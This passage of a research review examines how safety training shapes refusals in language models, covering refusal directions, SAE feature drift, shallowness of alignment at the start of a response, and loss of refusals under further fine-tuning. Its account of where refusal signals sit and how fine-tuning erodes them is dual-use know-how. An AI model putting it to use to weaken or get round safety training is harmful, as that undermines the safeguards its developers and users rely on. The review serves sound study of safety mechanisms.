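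If the update acts mainly on unsafe inputs, it is tempting to think that some part of the weights is reserved for safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. They took the strongest directions of the weight change from safety training, or from alignment training as a whole. Then they trained the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and measured how much of each new update U lay within those directions:

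share = ‖PU‖² / ‖U‖²

Here P keeps only the part of the update within the chosen directions. If these directions were specific to safety, the harmful and mathematical updates should overlap with them by different amounts. But about the same share of each update lay within them, and that share was no larger than for random sets of directions of the same size.

The directions were still unusually influential. When the researchers kept only the part of the mathematics-training update that lay in these directions, the model was more accurate than when they kept the part in an equal number of random directions. Doing the same with the update from harmful training made the model's answers more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that updates in these directions have a large effect on behaviour, whatever their purpose.

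This is consistent with the weight changes in the artificial models. P selects directions that an update writes to, whereas Jain and colleagues found selectivity mainly in the directions an update responds to. An update can respond only to unsafe inputs and still write to widely used directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions of activation space, which is also compatible with a refusal direction. Suppose activations have 1,000 numbers, and the two kinds of prompt vary in the same way in 999 of them but have different averages in the last. The two regions would overlap almost completely, yet one direction would separate the prompts. The results do count against treating the strongest directions of safety training as "safety weights" and citing them to explain a refusal. However, the study tested only linear directions in five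 models, so other methods might find individual weights that matter mainly for safety.

### Old features in new contexts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues propose in *Feature Drift* (2026) that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations on chat text only 7 to 8 per cent worse than the base models' activations on ordinary text, and most of that loss came from the switch to chat text.

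The two models nevertheless used different features on the same text. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17 per cent of all tokens. They then divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features and they shared 33, the ratio would be 33/167, or about 0.2.

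These measurements don't rule out new features. On the selected tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activations was 30 to 70 per cent as large as the squared difference between the two models. Part of that error could be something that chat training added, because an SAE trained on the base model can only express a change in terms of features it learned from that model, as in the studies of toxic personas.

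In their case study of refusal, Galichin and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They ranked the features separately for the base and chat models, and only 5 of the top 64 appeared in both rankings. They then combined the vectors of the top features to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

| Features used | Similarity to the refusal direction, features chosen in the base model | Similarity, features chosen in the chat model |
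|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

A cosine of 0.51 corresponds to only 26 per cent of the direction's squared length. Still, adding the combination of 64 features chosen in the chat model made it refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while the combination chosen in the base model made it refuse less than 5 per cent. So vectors from a dictionary made before chat training are enough to influence refusal, which is good evidence that the model can build much of the signal for refusal from features it already had.

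The contrast between the two columns is weaker evidence that the features drifted. The refusal direction is an average difference in the chat model's activations, so the features that differ most in that model are bound to approximate it better. Galichin and colleagues also took the chat model's activations at the last token of the chat template, but the base model's at a line break. Minder and colleagues had found that many chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens. Running the base model with the chat template would show how many of the 59 differing features reflect training rather than the change of token.

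### How an old label becomes wrong

Galichin and colleagues do not name the features that drifted, but an invented example shows how drift affects an explanation. Suppose an SAE feature in the base model is active on 40 of 10,000 web pages, all 40 of which are leaflets about the side effects of medicines, and on none of 200 harmful requests. Researchers label it "medicine leaflets", which correctly describes every text on which they saw it active.

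After safety training, the feature is active on the same 40 web pages and also on 150 of the 200 harmful requests. The label now fits 40 of 190 cases, or 21 per cent. An analyst who uses it to explain a refusal would wrongly conclude that the model refused because the request resembled a medicine leaflet. Rechecking the label on the original web pages wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the label still fits those pages. The analyst has to collect new examples from the prompts the chat model receives, including the template.

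The feature's effect may have changed too. Its vector is the same because the SAE is fixed, but safety training may have changed the later layers that use it. In the base model, the feature might have made words such as "dose" more likely, while in the chat model it might mainly lead to an apology. A label based only on the texts where the feature is active doesn't capture this change in effect.

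Relabelling the feature "harmful request" could also be a mistake. Perhaps it always represented warnings about danger, and leaflets were the most common example on the web. In that case the old label was too narrow, and training did not change what the feature represents. The analyst can test this by giving the base model the same harmful requests in the same template. If the feature is active there too, the old label was too narrow, but if it stays inactive, training changed when the feature responds.

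### Refusals on different grounds

Chat models also decline requests that are incomplete, that go beyond what they can do or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some directions were close, such as those for hate speech and help with crimes (cosine similarity 0.92). Others were nearly unrelated, such as those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous (−0.06).

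The source of the examples accounts for some of these differences. The direction for incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the safety direction from the same dataset, but only 0.13 with a safety direction from another dataset. The two safety directions had a similarity of 0.66. A low cosine similarity between two categories may therefore partly reflect how different authors wrote their prompts.

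Although the directions differed, adding any of them made the models refuse more often, with broadly similar effects on harmful and harmless requests. The style of refusal varied, however. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. Using SAEs, Joad and colleagues attribute this pattern to a core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a large number of more specialised ones.

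The similar effects are less surprising at high strength, because differences between directions cannot show up when the model refuses nearly everything. In one of the strongest tests, Gemma refused all the harmful requests and 97 per cent of the harmless ones. But some categories unrelated to safety responded more gradually, so the directions are not fully interchangeable.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with mismatched prompts by writing 213 sets of four. Each set has one request that the model should decline because it can't know the answer, one that it should decline for safety reasons, and an answerable version of each. For example, one request might ask for a fictional person's phone number and another for a real private individual's. The topic and form stay nearly the same within each set.

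In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a specific part, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine similarity, so they add no new evidence. For example, if two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.75, each has a component of √((1 + 0.75)/2), or 0.94, along the line halfway between them.

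Probes gave independent evidence that the overlap is lopsided. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions also classified about 80 to 86 per cent of the knowledge cases correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified only about 58 to 63 per cent of the safety cases correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal, while knowledge refusals also depend on an assessment of whether the question is answerable.

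They describe the model as first committing to refuse and later specifying the grounds. When they translated final-layer directions into words, the direction shared by both kinds of refusal favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two kinds separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The signal specific to the kind of refusal also became much stronger in the last layers.

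The evidence for this order is inconclusive. They measured the signal along a direction taken from the final layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information in another direction. The pattern held when they took the direction from other layers, but they did not correct for activations growing with depth, which could make late differences look larger. The probes also transferred unequally from the early layers onwards, so some information about the grounds seems to be present before the supposed commitment.

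Even a clear refusal signal may not lead to a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026) studied two chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They found that whether this signal leads to a refusal also depends on how the model represents its own persona in late layers.

### Evidence for "it refused because it recognised harm"

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process and a chat model declines, saying that it can't help with violence. That explanation is poor evidence of why the model refused. When Arditi and colleagues made Gemma refuse to discuss yoga, its answer cited possible danger, but a vector the researchers had added caused the refusal.

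A high reading along the refusal direction is only slightly more informative. Arditi and colleagues chose that direction for its effect on refusals, so a high reading is expected whenever the model refuses. The direction also overlaps considerably with the one for questions the model can't answer. The reading may help explain how the refusal came about, but it doesn't show that harm was the reason.

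To tell whether a model represents a request as harmful, researchers need a measure that is separate from refusal. They could use a balanced set like the one Joad and colleagues built for their steering tests, with harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful and harmless requests that it answers. A representation of harm should distinguish the harmful requests from the harmless ones whether or not the model refuses, even when they share their wording, so that the word "kill" alone isn't enough. If this measure is low for the request to kill a frozen process while the refusal signal is high, the model refused without representing the request as harmful. If the measure is high, the model mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, so it would be wrong to say that it "recognised" harm.

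The representation also has to cause the refusal. Researchers could take a similar request that the model answers, raise only its harm measure to the level of the refused request, and see whether the model now refuses. As a control, they could make a change of equal size in an unrelated direction. The persona and the rest of the prompt should stay the same. A clear result would show only that this much of the harm signal is enough to cause a refusal. The original refusal could still have had a second cause, such as a learned reaction to the word "kill". Researchers should therefore also replace that word with "stop" and see whether the answer and the harm measure change together.

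Researchers can't tell from these tests which round of training taught the model to recognise harm. To find out, they have to run the base model on the same requests in the same template and check the SAE labels in both models. If the base model already separates harmful requests from harmless ones that share their wording, safety training did not create the distinction, though it may have sharpened it or linked it to refusal. Researchers also need to check whether the base model's pretraining data included chatbot transcripts, because the model may have learned both the distinction and the refusals from transcripts shaped by an earlier model's safety training.

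## How far into a response safety training reaches, and whether it survives further training

Researchers usually measure the refusal direction just before a model begins its answer. But a refusal can be hundreds of tokens long, and safety training may affect some of them much more than others. Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model again for uses such as medicine or law, and this can change what an earlier explanation described.

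### Measuring the effect token by token

To measure token depth, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, take an unsafe answer and compute at each position t

δ(t) = log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the unsafe answer's token at position t, and π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after safety training. If a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, δ is log 10, or about 2.3. A δ of zero means training did not change that token's probability.

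Qi and colleagues, who found the effect concentrated in the first few tokens, instead used KL divergence, which covers every possible next token and so also reflects changes in style. They also found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

A base model can usually continue a refusal once it is given the first few words. When Qi and colleagues started base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. This resembles the wrapper account, because a small change to the opening triggers an ability the model already had.

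### Why training mostly changes the opening

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making its first token unlikely. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary safety training puts little pressure on the model to change the probabilities of later tokens. People who write demonstrations put the refusal at the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful ones left to penalise.

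Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal weakens along the response. They say this happens because later tokens depend on longer chains of context, which dilute the gradient, and because early positions influence every later prediction and so receive corrections from more terms of the loss than late positions do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later.

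The first reason is doubtful because a transformer uses the same number of layers to predict every token in a response. Both reasons would apply to any fine-tuning, so they can't explain why the divergence stays high throughout the response in models trained with some newer safety methods.

Bach and colleagues also count "base-favored" tokens, which the base model considers more probable than the chat model does. They found about 45 at the start of responses to harmful requests and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. They treat these tokens as a sign of unfinished safety training, but a harmful word that training had successfully suppressed would also be base-favored, so the count measures how much the two models differ. Most of the tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words, which suggests that much of the difference is style.

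*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts how it will continue, so the later tokens provide little training signal. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.02 for the first word of a refusal and 0.95 for the tenth, the gradient is about 20 times smaller at the tenth word.

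Lyu and colleagues prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities there is less than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. In two base Llama models, the probability of the next token of a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to an average of around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound is C, which is too loose to rule anything out. The average may include many near-certain tokens, for which the argument works, and others that the model still has to learn. The argument therefore explains why later tokens contribute less to training, but not why they would contribute almost nothing.

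### Training that reaches further

If the data are the main cause, different data should change the pattern. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came only after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The model then diverged more from the base model at tokens well past the opening, so training can evidently change predictions there when the examples call for it. General quality fell slightly, with the model winning 49.5 per cent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8.

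Kumar and colleagues changed the order of the data instead. They started with three chat models of 8 to 9 billion weights with their refusals removed, so π₀ in their measurements is not a raw base model. They sorted pairs of safe and unsafe answers by how much closer the model's own answer was to the safe one than to the unsafe one, then trained with DPO in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. After each stage, the trained model became the new reference model. Both this curriculum and the ordinary DPO they compared it with used small LoRA adapters.

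Over positions 20 to 100, ordinary DPO suppressed unsafe tokens by a mean of 3.3, and the curriculum by 9.0. These are natural logarithms, so a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum. On three sets of unfamiliar requests, 23.5 per cent of answers were harmful with ordinary DPO and 9.9 per cent with the curriculum.

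Kumar and colleagues describe this as deeper alignment. Suppression did increase, but perhaps without shifting toward later positions. It was about 3 times as large as with ordinary DPO when summed over all positions, and 2.7 times as large at positions 20 to 100, so it grew by a similar factor everywhere. Moving the reference may be part of the reason, because DPO keeps a model close to its reference, and a moving reference lets the model drift further from where it started. But this can't fully explain the safer answers, because an earlier curriculum that also moved the reference left the share of harmful answers at about 19 per cent.

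Even ordinary DPO made the later unsafe tokens 27 times less likely in these models, so its effect extended beyond the first few tokens.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment, commits to a decision and then replies. The divergence caused by training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the reply. Changing the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. As in an ordinary refusal, the reply largely follows from the preceding text, but here that text is an assessment instead of a stock phrase.

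### A safety signal late in the response

A model may still represent harm at positions where its output shows no sign of safety training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, looked for such a signal in several families of chat models. They cut off recorded answers at 25-token intervals, up to 500 tokens, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and trained a linear probe on the activations at that marker. The probe separated harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5 per cent accuracy, and the signal was still there after 2,500 tokens. Probes on the last token the model had written did considerably worse.

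The marker also made many of the models stop and refuse. A distilled DeepSeek model refused less reliably, but the probe worked almost perfectly on it too. This suggests a chat model can still assess an answer part-way through, even if its output doesn't reflect that assessment.

It is less clear that the assessment is active while the model writes. The marker is new input, and the model may combine information there that it had not combined at the previous token. Chat training also seems to attach many features to such markers, as Minder and colleagues found with crosscoders. A long harmful text contains plenty of evidence about its subject, so the probe might make the same classification from a base model's activations. Running it on base models would show how much of the signal comes from safety training.

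### Safety judgements in the pretraining text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved part of safety training into pretraining. They split web documents into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", placing the label after the passage. Unsafe labels also included the kind of danger and were followed by a token that signals the model to stop. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens of this labeled web text. Instruction training then used the same format, so the model labels its own answers as it writes them.

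A comparison model was trained on these verdicts only after pretraining. It recognised 80.35 per cent of unsafe responses, while the original model recognised 91.22 per cent. The original model also raised slightly more false alarms, since 94.89 per cent of its "unsafe" verdicts were right, compared with 97.75 per cent for the comparison model.

Both models stayed safe after further training on school mathematics, so the verdicts in pretraining gave no clear advantage there. After further training on harmful answers, the habit of judging faded quickly in the second model but lasted longer in the first.

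These tests assumed that the developer controls both the later fine-tuning and how the model is run, and can use that control to reinforce the habit. The habit was not permanent, even though it was learned in pretraining. Without this control, the first model's share of harmful answers rose from 0 to 20.75 per cent after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7.00 to 79.50 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

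Li, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which the only forbidden knowledge is how to cause a harmful effect. Small models could infer this from permitted statements about side effects, even when the training text was filtered so that it never stated it. After harmless fine-tuning, a model pretrained on the filtered text gave harmful answers 43.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for a model that had also seen safety verdicts. The first model did not learn its harmful answers from any single document, so searching for one would not explain them.

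Including safety verdicts in pretraining data also makes it harder to isolate safety training by comparing a chat model with its base model. If the base model already produces safety verdicts on its own text, the difference between the two models leaves out part of what the developers did to make the chat model safe.

### Fine-tuning a safety-trained model again

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but it doesn't always. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on three ordinary tasks, then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models answered. Before this fine-tuning, the share was 1.5 per cent for Llama and 1.8 per cent for Gemma.

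| New task | Llama 2 7B Chat, ordinary training | Llama 2 7B Chat, opening protected | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary training | Gemma 1.1 7B, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

In Llama, protecting the opening of the response prevented most of the damage, which is good evidence that the model lost its refusals through changes to the opening. The protected model learned the first two tasks almost as well, but scored 37.4 per cent in mathematics instead of 41.7. Gemma lost hardly any refusals even without the protection.

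Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, examined what happens inside a model when it loses its refusals. They represent refusal by a small set of k perpendicular directions instead of one. If the columns of B₀ and B₁ are these directions before and after further training, the drift is

1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀB₁‖

where ‖·‖ here is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Drift is 0 if the two sets span the same space and 1 if they are perpendicular. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also track how strongly harmful requests activate the old directions, and whether that activation is distorted, for example by becoming concentrated in fewer of them. A further measure, interference, is the share of the training's push on the activations that falls within the old directions.

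Suppose that harmful and harmless requests differ by (4, 0) on average before further training and by (3, 3) after it. The signal along the old direction has fallen from 4 to 3. The new difference has a length of 4.2, slightly more than before, but its direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the old one, a drift of 0.29. An analyst could report a weaker or stronger refusal signal, depending on the direction used. To find out which direction matters, the analyst would have to intervene on each and see whether the refusals change.

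As Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began to comply with more harmful requests, drift and interference increased, and such requests activated the old directions less. But the further training consisted of ten harmful examples. Training a model to comply is bound to disturb its refusal signal, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen to a model retrained for medicine. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained models with a penalty on changes within the refusal directions. These models gave harmful answers about as rarely as the originals and remained competitive on tasks such as school mathematics, which is better evidence that the directions matter.

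Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, studied models that others had fine-tuned for professional use. They used Arditi and colleagues' selection method to find each model's most effective refusal direction and recorded where they found it, counting positions from the end of the prompt.

| Model | New subject | Location before | Location after |
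|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Medicine | Layer 14, last token | Layer 13, fifth from last |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Law | Layer 14, last token | Layer 12, second from last |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Finance | Layer 14, last token | Layer 12, fifth from last |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | Layer 31, last token | Layer 21, last token |
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | Layer 31, last token | Layer 31, fifth from last |

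Some of these moves may be due to chance. The search picks the best of many candidates, and when several are almost equally good, a different sample of prompts could change which one it picks. Repeating the search on the original model with new prompts would show how far the location moves without fine-tuning. The ten-layer jump in the medical Gemma seems less likely to be chance than a one-layer move.

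For the medical Llama, Chhabra and colleagues also measured how much layer 13 adds along a refusal direction r when the request is harmful. With weights W₁ and input x₁ in the original model, and W₂ and x₂ in the fine-tuned one, the loss splits into two parts:

r · W₁x₁ − r · W₂x₂ = r · (W₁ − W₂)x₂ + r · W₁(x₁ − x₂)

The amount a layer adds can change because its own weights changed or because its input did. Layer 13 added about a quarter less than before, almost entirely because earlier layers had stopped supplying some of the signal. An analyst who looked for damage in layer 13's weights would have found almost nothing wrong.

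The original direction remained useful in the new location. When Chhabra and colleagues strengthened it in the weights of layer 13, the share of harmful answers in one adversarial test fell from 31 to 4 per cent. Strengthening the fine-tuned model's own direction in the same layer lowered it only to 25 per cent. The differences on their other tests were smaller, and results on one got slightly worse with either direction.

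A model's behaviour alone may not show that an old explanation no longer holds. All three fine-tuned Llama models still refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, although the best location for their refusal direction had changed. Someone who kept monitoring layer 14 at the last token could not have learned of the change from the models' answers. After any further training, researchers need to repeat the search and the interventions before they reuse an explanation.

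### Explaining the rest of the response

The effect of safety training on a whole answer y is a sum of its effects on the separate tokens:

log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Suppose a base model opens its response with "I cannot" 10 per cent of the time, and the safety-trained model does so 95 per cent of the time. After that opening, both continue with "help, because this could injure someone" 90 per cent of the time. The base model then gives the full refusal 9 per cent of the time, and the trained model gives it 85.5 per cent of the time. Training has made the full refusal 9.5 times as likely, entirely by making the opening more likely.

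Safety training explains why the model began this refusal, but the way it continued comes from pretraining. The words about injury would not have appeared without the opening, but the base model would have written them just as readily after it, so they are weak evidence of what triggered the refusal. Input attributions can also differ between positions. The opening might depend mostly on a word in the request, and the next sentence mostly on "I cannot".

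Safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a response may still change many layers of the model. The probability of the first token depends on every layer, and in the medical Llama, changes in earlier layers weakened the refusal signal at the layer where researchers measured it. To locate the effect by layer and by token, researchers could copy the base model's activations into the safety-trained model one layer at a time, separately at the first, tenth and fiftieth tokens. The first-token results alone would show which layers matter for the opening of the response.

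In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against extending such findings beyond the models and checkpoints tested. They argue that the evidence does not show that all safety-trained models share one shallow structure, or that the components behind refusal sit in the same layers in other models. The results here support that caution, since Llama 2 lost refusals after harmless fine-tuning that left Gemma almost unaffected. Most of these experiments also used open models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Token depth still needs to be measured in much larger models and in models trained to reason before they answer.
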